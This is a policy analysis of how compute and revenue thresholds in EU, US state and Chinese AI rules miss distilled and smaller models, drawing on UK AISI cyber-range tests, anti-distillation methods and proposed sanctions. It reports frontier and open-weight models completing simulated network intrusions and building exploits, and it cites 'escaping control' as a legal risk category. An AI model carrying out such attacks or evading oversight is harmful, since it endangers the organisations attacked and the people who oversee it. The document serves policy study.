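The laws' definitions of danger also depend on compute. In California, a "catastrophic risk" is the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or other serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. A distilled model trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could cause the same harm in any of these ways without legally posing a catastrophic risk. Developers don't have to report incidents involving such models, though California encourages them to.

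The legislature wrote in its findings that the law aims to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and further legislation may then be needed. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions.

### The revenue threshold

The fullest duties apply only to a developer that has trained a frontier model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a large group from avoiding the law by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. A team owned by Alibaba would count as large if it trained a big enough model.

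A well-funded start-up with few customers could raise from investors the roughly $70 million needed for a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run long before it earned $500 million a year. Such a company only has to publish basic facts about its frontier model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't need a safety framework or a summary of any tests.

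The penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is narrower still. Its fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have duties under the Act, but the clause sets no fine for ignoring them. The Act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do AI research.

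Even a large developer can have models that fall outside these laws, because the framework and transparency report apply only to its frontier models. If a company distilled its flagship into a small model trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a twentieth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, it wouldn't have to publish a risk assessment for the small model. The laws may cover only the newest flagships. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 was 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would put even that model below the threshold.

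### The distillation clause that New York removed

New York briefly had a law that covered distilled models. The original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, counted models made from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation" as frontier models themselves. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that knowledge distillation meant using a larger model or its output to train a smaller model with similar capabilities. The clause applied only if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million.

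Hochul signed the Act on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley, the amendment removed the distillation clause, a yearly audit requirement, and a ban on releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also aligned New York's definitions with California's.

The original clause would not have covered most small developers anyway. At Heim and Koessler's rate, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model costs about $540 in compute on four billion tokens and about $13,000 on 100 billion. Even if API fees counted as compute costs, a developer paying $20 per million tokens would have to buy 250 billion tokens to reach $5 million. The Act's main duties also applied only to developers who had spent a total of more than $100 million on training frontier models.

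The clause was better suited to a rich company that distilled a rival's model on a large scale. Even then, New York would have had to show that the company used a frontier model's outputs, and the teacher's provider would have held most of the evidence. The company could also have argued that its student was not smaller than the teacher, or not similarly capable. The amendment removed the important principle that a model's origins can make it subject to the law, but it probably affected very few developers.

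California had already dropped a broader approach. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a May 2024 draft of SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, that would have covered any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to match the performance of a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2024. The compute threshold would therefore have fallen as training became more efficient. The final bill used fixed thresholds instead, including one for fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at a cost of over $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and his veto message mentioned the debate over whether to regulate by cost and computation or by a system's actual risks.

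### Federal law and voluntary agreements

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers, and Cooley reports that in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override them. If Congress did so without creating federal duties, even the largest American developers would have only the EU's rules and their own promises to follow.

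The most recent agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary. All six companies are large and American, so it leaves out the Chinese developers accused of distillation and the small developers who adapt open-weight models.

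Developers also let government institutes test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first such agreements with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024, and UK AISI tests models under similar voluntary arrangements. Developers that cooperate can give testers access that ordinary customers don't have. In the joint test of Kimi K3, for example, the two institutes could compare it with American models whose outer safeguards were off.

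CAISI and UK AISI didn't need Moonshot's cooperation to test Kimi K3 itself, because anyone can download an open-weight model. Voluntary testing therefore depends less on size than the laws do. The two institutes have examined models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, developers that don't appear in the accord and may fall below every compute threshold. But without a developer's cooperation, the institutes can test a model only after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw downloaded copies. They also have to choose what to test. A new Moonshot model attracts their attention, but one of the many thousands of adapted Qwen models probably won't.

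A small developer with a closed model is harder to test than a lab that has an agreement with a testing institute or a developer whose model anyone can download. It has no such agreement, and outsiders can't download its model, so testers can only query the model as customers, through whatever filters the developer has added.

### What China requires

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, with no compute or revenue threshold. If the service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A small developer can therefore have duties in China that it wouldn't have in California or the EU.

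These assessments mostly concern the content of a model's output. The 2024 technical standard for them called for at least 2,000 test questions, on subjects such as threats to the political system, discrimination, and violations of other people's rights. It didn't require developers to measure whether a model can build an exploit or help someone make a weapon. The Measures also leave out organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so publishing a model's parameters for use abroad doesn't by itself trigger an assessment.

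Some Chinese companies have made broader commitments. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, in which developers agreed to publish how they would assess severe risks. It has since published GLM-5.3's scores on building exploits, but it presented them mainly as evidence of the model's usefulness to defenders. The scores give some indication of the model's ability, but they don't show whether Zhipu had decided in advance how much hacking ability would be too much, or what it would do if a model exceeded that limit.

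Chinese researchers also run dangerous-capability tests outside these companies. In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which reports tests of Chinese and American models for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and self-replication. But the 2023 rules don't require developers to use these outside testers before releasing a model.

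### Three developers compared

The start-up in the first case is American and fine-tunes an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on four billion tokens from a closed teacher. Assuming that the original developer pre-trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, the total is

1.92 × 10<sup>24</sup> + 0.00077 × 10<sup>24</sup> ≈ 1.92 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

This is about 19% of the EU threshold and 2% of the American one. Adding the estimate for the teacher's work raises the total only to 1.93 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

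The assumption about pre-training matters more. Alibaba says it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take 6.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP before any distillation, and training it on about 52 trillion would reach the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An open-weight model of this size could plausibly cross that threshold in the future, but it would still be far below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

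The second case is a Chinese company that releases a large open-weight model. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, one such model, took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, though newer models may have used more. The third case is an American company with a new flagship model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and revenue well over $500 million.

| Rules | US start-up, 1.92 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Chinese developer, 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Company above every threshold |
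|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Outside. Its modification is too small to make it a provider | Must summarise its training data and name teachers. Must test only if the Commission designates the model | Must test |
| California SB 53 | Outside | Outside | Must publish and follow a framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Outside | Outside | Must publish and follow a framework, and register |
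| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Outside | Outside | Must register. Framework and yearly audit from 2028 |
| White House accord | Not a signatory | Not a signatory | Voluntary controls and outside auditor, if it signed |
| CAISI and UK AISI | No agreement, but they can test any model it publishes | They can test the model after release | Can agree to tests before release |
| China's Interim Measures | Outside, unless it serves the Chinese public | Security assessment if it serves the Chinese public | Outside, unless it serves the Chinese public |

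None of these rules requires the start-up to test its model for dangerous capabilities. The Chinese developer doesn't have to test either, unless the Commission intervenes. If the Chinese developer trained its next model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and offered it in the EU, it would have the same duty to test as OpenAI or Anthropic.

Both models used too little training compute for the state laws to cover them, so removing the laws' $500 million revenue threshold would not change that.

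### Outside the law or out of reach

The start-up would break no safety law by releasing its model without testing it, so stricter enforcement wouldn't help. The EU already requires the Chinese developer with a model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to test. A lower threshold wouldn't change its obligations, but the Commission may struggle to enforce them.

How hard it is for the Commission to enforce the AI Act against a company depends on what the company has in Europe. A provider of a model with systemic risk can't use the open-source exemption, so it has to appoint a representative in the EU. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are serious threats to a company such as Alibaba, which sells cloud services to European customers, but much less so to a company that only posts its model's parameters online and has no European office, staff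 or income. The Commission could restrict the model's sale, but Europeans who had already downloaded it would still have it.

American states would have similar trouble if a Chinese company used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train a model. New York's Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which could include a Chinese model running on a server in Manhattan. But the attorney general would have trouble collecting a fine from a company in China. California's law doesn't state a territorial limit, and Cooley notes that the state's courts generally presume its laws don't apply outside California.

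Regulators also depend on developers for the facts that decide who is covered. Only the developer knows exactly how much compute it used and which models' outputs it trained on, and outsiders often can't work this out from the finished model. An American company that lies about these facts risks an investigation by a government that can demand its records, while a foreign company faces less risk.

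## Does testing the largest developers still protect against distilled models?

Most developers of distilled models have no legal duty to test them, but tests at the largest developers can still offer some protection by giving early warning. If tests show that a frontier model can break into company networks, other developers' models will probably be able to do so later, and defenders can prepare. This only works if the largest developers reach dangerous abilities first and others follow slowly enough for people to act.

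### Why new abilities tend to appear at the largest developers first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this order should hold even as AI gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. In their model, a developer's performance p depends on i, the money it invests in training compute:

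p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i))

As chips get cheaper, a dollar buys more operations, and as researchers find better algorithms, each operation yields more performance. A fixed level of performance then costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. By the time a small company can afford to train last year's best model, the largest developers have trained a better one. New abilities, including dangerous ones, therefore tend to appear first at the developers who spend the most.

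They define the "critical period" as the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors, and want governments to use it to prepare. They conclude that overseeing the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

Distillation shortens this period. Suppose a leading developer spends ten times as much on training compute as a follower, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for any given ability threefold each year. That is the low end of the range of 3 to 60 times a year cited by Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. If nothing else changes, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

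log(10) / log(3) ≈ 2.1 years.

Now suppose distillation also saves the follower a factor of four, in line with Epoch AI's guess of "several times". The follower has to make up only a factor of 2.5, which takes

log(2.5) / log(3) ≈ 0.8 years,

or about ten months. The lags that testers have measured are mostly shorter than that, so at least one of these assumptions is too cautious.

Pilz and colleagues didn't consider distillation. In their basic model, developers have only the abilities of models they train themselves. They later discuss customers who use a model through an API, but not customers who train another model on its answers. The omission matters because cheaper chips and better algorithms help both leaders and followers, while distilling a rival's model helps only the follower and so shrinks the leader's advantage. Distillation alone is unlikely to put the follower ahead, because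 it requires an existing model that already has much of the ability.

The teacher's provider also has some control over what others can copy. If it tests a model before selling access, it learns which abilities are dangerous before outsiders can collect any of the model's answers. It can then block certain answers, hide the model's reasoning or delay the release. However, a student can still learn through RL what the provider withheld, as Zhipu says GLM-5.3 did by practising hacking tasks.

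Heim and Koessler make a similar case for using compute to decide which models to examine. They say the main purposes of compute thresholds are to show regulators where large risks might be and to make companies spend enough on understanding those risks. They would also let developers drop precautions triggered by a threshold if tests showed the precautions weren't needed.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which discusses GPT-4 as a current model, argues that the frontier language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, and that regulators should therefore look for new dangers in those models.

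### Hooker's critique

Others doubt that compute predicts danger well enough even for this purpose. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects the current thresholds to fail. On one public leaderboard, the best score for models with up to 13 billion parameters roughly doubled in two years, from about 39% to 77%. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion.

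Hooker attributes much of this progress to better data and training methods, including distillation from stronger teachers. Counting training compute misses most of the benefit of these methods. It also gives two models the same risk rating if they used the same amount of compute, even if only one had safety training.

Hooker also objects that governments never justified the numbers they chose. Researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can say whether 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is the right threshold. The US executive order of 2023 set a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One model soon exceeded it sixfold but did not seem clearly more dangerous than earlier ones.

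These examples are stronger evidence against fixed thresholds than against the warning argument. BLOOM came out in 2022 and Aya 23 in 2024, so the comparison shows a newer small model beating an older large one, which is what the access effect predicts. It doesn't show a small model gaining an ability before the best models of its own time. The comparisons also measure size by parameters instead of training compute, and training a small model on enough data can take a lot of compute.

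Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about the purpose of compute thresholds, which they see as only a first filter.

That reply works better when the threshold catches a harmless model, because later tests can clear it. If the threshold misses a dangerous model, there are no later tests to correct the mistake, and the errors distillation produces are mostly of this kind.

Heim and Koessler also recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because developers fine-tune models so often that updating the total each time would be impractical. Including fine-tuning compute wouldn't help much to catch distilled models, because a student model can gain a lot of ability from very little fine-tuning.

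Developers can also improve a model after training by giving it more computing power for each task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a threshold as capable as those above it. A regulator could try to count this compute too, but the count would then depend on how each customer used the model. The paper adds that a GPT-4-level model probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times the usual compute without much more research. Distillation may ease that limit, since models distilled from reasoning models learn to work on a problem for much longer.

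### Does a fixed threshold catch up with smaller developers?

Growth in training runs might solve the problem, because many developers who are below the thresholds today could be above them by the end of 2028. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by then, and that 81 would exceed 10<sup>26</sup>.

But the compute needed for a given dangerous ability also falls over time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which supports using compute to govern AI, acknowledges that better hardware and software will weaken many compute-based rules over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will take about 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. A fixed threshold could therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models even if it covers more models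 every year.

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, adds that frontier models might speed this up if they become good enough at AI research to find more efficient training methods. Smaller developers could then reach dangerous abilities with less compute. Kembery calls this a "slipstream effect". Distillation is similar because the leaders' spending makes progress cheaper for the developers behind them.

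### Two conditions for an effective threshold

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two conditions for a training threshold to be effective:

- Advanced models must require large clusters of chips that governments monitor.
- Models that developers can train below the threshold must not be dangerous.

He wrote these conditions for a much stricter policy, an international ban on training above a certain amount of compute. Under a ban, even one dangerous model below that limit is a serious failure. A testing rule can tolerate more such models, but the conditions still help show what distillation changes.

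Distillation weakens the condition about large clusters. Training the original teacher still takes a large cluster, which Barnett puts at 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a frontier model. But fine-tuning a student takes far fewer chips, and even the full training of Olmo 3 used only 1,024. A government that watched only the largest clusters would detect the teacher's training run but not the student's.

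The condition that smaller models are harmless probably no longer holds for hacking. GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits, and anyone can download it. Outsiders don't know exactly how much compute it used, but even ten times Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, a comparable Chinese model, would be below the American threshold.

Other dangerous models below the thresholds may have gone unnoticed because their developers don't have to check for dangers. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, even a model's developer may discover some dangers only after release. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK have not set up any independent technical way to check whether someone has used distillation to get around a threshold.

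### How much time does a warning give?

A warning is useful only if people can act on it before the ability spreads. The time to spare is

U = L − (T + P + D)

where L is the lag, T is the time needed to test the leading model, P is the time needed to publish the result, and D is the time defenders need to prepare. If U is positive, defenders finish preparing with U days left. If it is negative, the other models arrive first.

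One real example is The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. UK AISI found that it was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, 100 days after that announcement, succeeded in 1 of 10. Moonshot planned to publish K3's parameters by 27 July, 111 days after the announcement, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that it later did.

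The table compares this 111-day lag with a 213-day lag (about seven months), the upper end of UK AISI's estimate for recent open-weight models. It assumes that testing takes 14 days and publishing takes 7. The first two preparation times are illustrative. The third is the time between the governor signing New York's amended AI law and the law taking effect.

| Response to the warning | Preparation | Time to spare, 111-day lag | Time to spare, 213-day lag |
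|---|---|---|---|
| Fix urgent software flaws | 14 days | 76 days | 178 days |
| Improve a company's network security | 90 days | 0 days | 102 days |
| Bring a new law into force | 280 days | −190 days | −88 days |

An organised security team can do a lot in a few months, but a legislature that starts only after the warning needs longer, even without counting the time to write and pass the law. Preparation time also varies greatly among organisations. In December 2026, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to find and address vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Some older systems can't be updated at all, and he advised taking those offline.

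### Why 111 days is only a rough figure

Kimi K3 did worse than Mythos Preview, completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 22. With only ten attempts each, the difference between K3's one success and Mythos Preview's three could easily be chance, but K3's lower average also suggests it was weaker. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The lag until an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview is therefore probably longer than 111 days.

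The testing conditions also differed. UK AISI and CAISI described their assessment of K3 as preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. The dates mark different kinds of release, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, while Moonshot let anyone download K3. Neither date shows when the developer first had a working model.

The 111 days also do not measure how quickly distillation spreads an ability. Moonshot is unlikely to have collected many answers from a model that Anthropic had not made generally available. It may have used other models, its own reinforcement learning, or both.

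Test results may also overstate how soon an open-weight model becomes dangerous in practice. Jack Clark (Import AI, 2026) thinks open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. If he is right, defenders have more time than the tests suggest. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but his view fits UK AISI's finding that open-weight models were further behind on long attacks than on short tasks.

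### A warning can come late

The largest developers have continued to reach new hacking abilities first. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results on Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network than The Last Ones. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route to the end. Both OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

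Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run. But UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and one of Windows' main protections was off. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. Haigh cautioned that the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

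Testing and publishing can use up much of the lag. According to AFP, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. UK AISI published this result 89 days later. Defenders who waited for it would have had about 33 days to prepare if the lag was four months, or about 124 days if it was seven. They may have had other warnings about Astra before December, but they couldn't have learned from those how it would perform on this network.

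Developers can avoid some of this delay by testing before release. But evaluators also need tests hard enough to reveal a new ability, and The Last Ones no longer clearly separated the best models once several could finish it.

### When the warning isn't enough

If defenders run out of time, nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model, as UK AISI points out. Barnett says the parameters of a leading open-weight model take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

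Defenders also can't assume that a student model will behave like the teacher that triggered the warning. Testing the teacher can give them reason to expect better automated hacking, but it may not show which systems a particular student will attack well.

Preparation helps more against some dangers than others. In cybersecurity, companies can use a leading model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work as well in biology, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Governments could use the time to control laboratory equipment or screen orders for synthetic DNA, but those measures can be slow to introduce.

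The leader's advantage also matters less once a follower's model can cause serious harm. If that model can already break into an ordinary hospital's network, a large company's model that is better at hacking protects the hospital only if someone uses it to improve the hospital's defences.

### What changes if companies withhold their best models?

Withholding a model could lengthen the lag, because outsiders can't train on its answers. It could also shorten the time defenders need to prepare if the developer gives them early access. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, the company launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to help secure critical software.

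Some evidence suggests that early access helped. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarizes a study comparing 13 large US firms that had Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology firms that couldn't get it. The US firms disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. The gain fell to about 40% in a comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms. Anthropic chose the participants, and the study counts disclosed flaws, not repaired ones, so the effect on security is uncertain.

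The benefit of a longer lag is harder to see. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones only a few months after Mythos Preview did, even though Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview. Withholding a model also loses much of its effect when a competitor releases a similar one. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, and sceptics quoted by Epoch AI noted that it performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks.

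A later test suggests that restricted models may have only a modest lead on some tasks. The evaluation company Vals had models attack two simulated company networks, according to Mediafax, citing WIRED. A restricted-access OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives, while a downloadable DeepSeek model met 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21. But an attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model, so an attacker could make many more attempts for the same money.

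A withheld model's abilities can also spread indirectly. If a company uses the model to train a smaller public one, outsiders can distill the smaller one. They would probably get only part of the original's ability, but keeping the largest model private would protect less than it seemed to.

Withholding a model can deprive defenders of the warning that testing it would provide. Suppose a company discovers a dangerous ability in an internal model and says nothing for three months. If other developers are four months behind, defenders have one month left when they find out. A rule that requires public disclosure only at release would allow this. Keeping the model private but quickly publishing the test results and giving defenders access to the model would preserve much more of the benefit.

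### "Largest first" and "only the largest"

Testing the largest developers first is still a sensible use of limited resources. The best evidence comes from hacking, where closed models from large developers were the first to complete The Last Ones, build full exploits and solve Zero Energy. Distillation helps other developers catch up sooner, but it hasn't changed who reaches these capabilities first.

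The case for this priority is strongest for general-purpose models. Pilz and colleagues note that the protein-structure model AlphaFold used only about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold. A specialised biological model could become dangerous before any large language model had the same ability, so testing the largest developers might not give any warning.

Testing only the largest developers is no longer enough to protect against AI-assisted hacking. Models that probably fall below the American threshold can now build some working exploits, and the state laws don't require their developers to check for that ability before release. Distillation is only part of the reason. Even if providers stopped it, cheaper training, reinforcement learning and existing open-weight models would still let smaller developers make progress.

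The evidence doesn't yet show whether testing only the largest developers would miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody has publicly shown that a distilled model below the thresholds gives practical help with this. But evaluators have run few suitable tests, and the developers of those models don't have to run any.

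## How could oversight reach the developers it now misses?

Mandatory testing can miss an American start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model, a Chinese company with no office in Europe, and a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, each for a different reason. Some proposals would make distillation harder, others would extend testing requirements to more developers, and a few would limit the harm that untested models can do.

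### Making closed models harder to distill

Providers can act without a new law. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI asked American AI companies to detect suspicious accounts and usage, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share what they learn with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. Sharing matters because a distillation campaign spread over several companies may look ordinary to each of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing such information by April, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

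Many providers also hide their models' reasoning. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic added further protections in October by stopping users from modifying a conversation's history and strengthening the separation between its models.

According to Help Net Security, a provider can alter its answers by limiting the depth of the reasoning, varying its style, or switching a suspected distiller to a weaker model without saying so. It can also use differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs but can make them less accurate.

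These measures hurt honest customers if the provider wrongly suspects them. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 distillers and about 1,000 honest customers.

Some of those customers could be safety testers, who also send many systematic questions. A tester who unknowingly received a weaker model's answers would underestimate the model they meant to test. The agencies therefore advise providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but a provider can tell only the evaluators it knows about.

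### Answers that teach badly

Researchers have also tried to make a teacher's reasoning useless for training but still useful to readers. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, changed how the teacher chooses each token. Their method gives every candidate token the score

log(p)/τ + λΔ

and then converts the scores into probabilities. Here p is the teacher's original probability for the token, τ is the temperature, and Δ estimates how much training on that token would harm a stand-in student. The provider uses a stand-in because it doesn't know which model a distiller will train. λ sets the strength of the defence, so a higher λ makes the teacher choose more tokens that are plausible but bad to learn from.

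With this method, the teacher could still solve 70% of maths problems, but a student trained on its answers did worse than before training. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy was cut to 20%.

But the teacher's reasoning can become unreadable. In one example from a setting with about 71% accuracy, the teacher repeated the word "fiber" when asked about a painter's sales, then solved the problem correctly. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that this method often produces nonsense and repeated words, and that another defence makes the reasoning change topic abruptly. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) instead proposes rewriting the reasoning to keep its information while making it harder to learn from.

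In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on for the teacher model, called CALA, so that the provider doesn't have to run a stand-in student model for every token. They compared CALA with antidistillation sampling on school maths problems, at four defence strengths.

| Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy, antidistillation sampling | Student's accuracy, CALA |
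|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 61.0% | 55.5% |
| About 84% | 55.7% | 50.8% |
| About 79% | 50.4% | 47.3% |
| About 65% | 38.6% | 34.2% |

CALA protected the teacher better than antidistillation sampling at every strength. It also made the teacher only about 22% slower, while antidistillation sampling made it take about three and a half times as long. But strong protection makes the teacher much worse for honest users. Moving from CALA's weakest setting to its strongest lowered the student's score by 21 points and the teacher's by 25. When Dao and colleagues simulated a distiller who adapted to the strongest setting, the student regained about 10 points.

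A provider could use the strong setting only on suspicious accounts, but it would risk giving bad answers to honest customers flagged by mistake. Both studies used a teacher with 7 billion parameters and students with about 3 billion, so they provide little evidence about how well the methods would protect a frontier model.

### Why providers probably can't stop distillation

Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that fully restricting distillation "seems almost impossible". An API has to give paying customers useful answers, and a developer can train on them. A company could offer its best models only inside its own products, but Lambert doubts that any leading developer will give up its API soon.

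The amount of data distillers need supports his view. Anthropic estimated early on that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. A 99% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave about 1.5 million, more than the 1.2 million examples used to train the OpenThoughts student model. In another experiment, a student model improved greatly at maths with only 920 examples. Strong defences could therefore hamper a company that wants to copy a wide range of skills but barely affect one that wants a single narrow skill.

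Even partial success in limiting distillation could give defenders more time. In the earlier example, where the leader has ten times the follower's compute, cutting distillation's compute saving from fourfold to twofold would lengthen the follower's delay from about 10 months to about 18. The real gain would probably be smaller, because followers can also distill open-weight models and use reinforcement learning.

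Lambert thinks restricting chip sales would do far more. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to add three bills on AI chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package. The think tank IAPS warns in *AI Distillation Attacks* that distillers could also benefit from remote access to American chips outside the countries of concern.

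Chip controls would make pre-training and reinforcement learning harder for Chinese developers, but they would do little to constrain small developers, because fine-tuning takes little computing power.

### Punishing foreign distillers

Congress has focused on penalties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would have the State Department identify and publicly name foreign companies that extract capabilities from closed American models without permission. Officials would then decide whether to put later offenders on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell them. The president could also freeze their American assets.

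On 22 April, one day before the White House released its memo on distillation, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Support was unanimous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models*. The Straits Times reported that the House's China committee wanted to go further and refer cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution.

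The Senate's version, the BLADE Act, would authorise export controls and financial sanctions (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). Zhou reported in mid-October that the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the House bill. She argues that slowing foreign developers would give the United States more time to develop its own models safely. That could happen if the sanctions deter companies that need American chips, customers or banks. But the House bill doesn't require anyone to test a student model, and a company under sanctions could still publish one. The bill also doesn't apply to American distillers or to distillation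 from open-weight models.

### A lower threshold for distilled models

A government could instead accept that distillation will continue and change how it counts compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar techniques can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. They propose lowering the thresholds by the same factor for models made this way, to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the United States and 10<sup>24</sup> in the EU. Multiplying the model's compute by ten and keeping the current thresholds would have the same effect.

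The table applies different savings to the start-up's model and the Chinese model from the earlier comparison of laws.

| Assumed saving from distillation | Start-up's model counts as | Chinese model counts as |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 2.5-fold | 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
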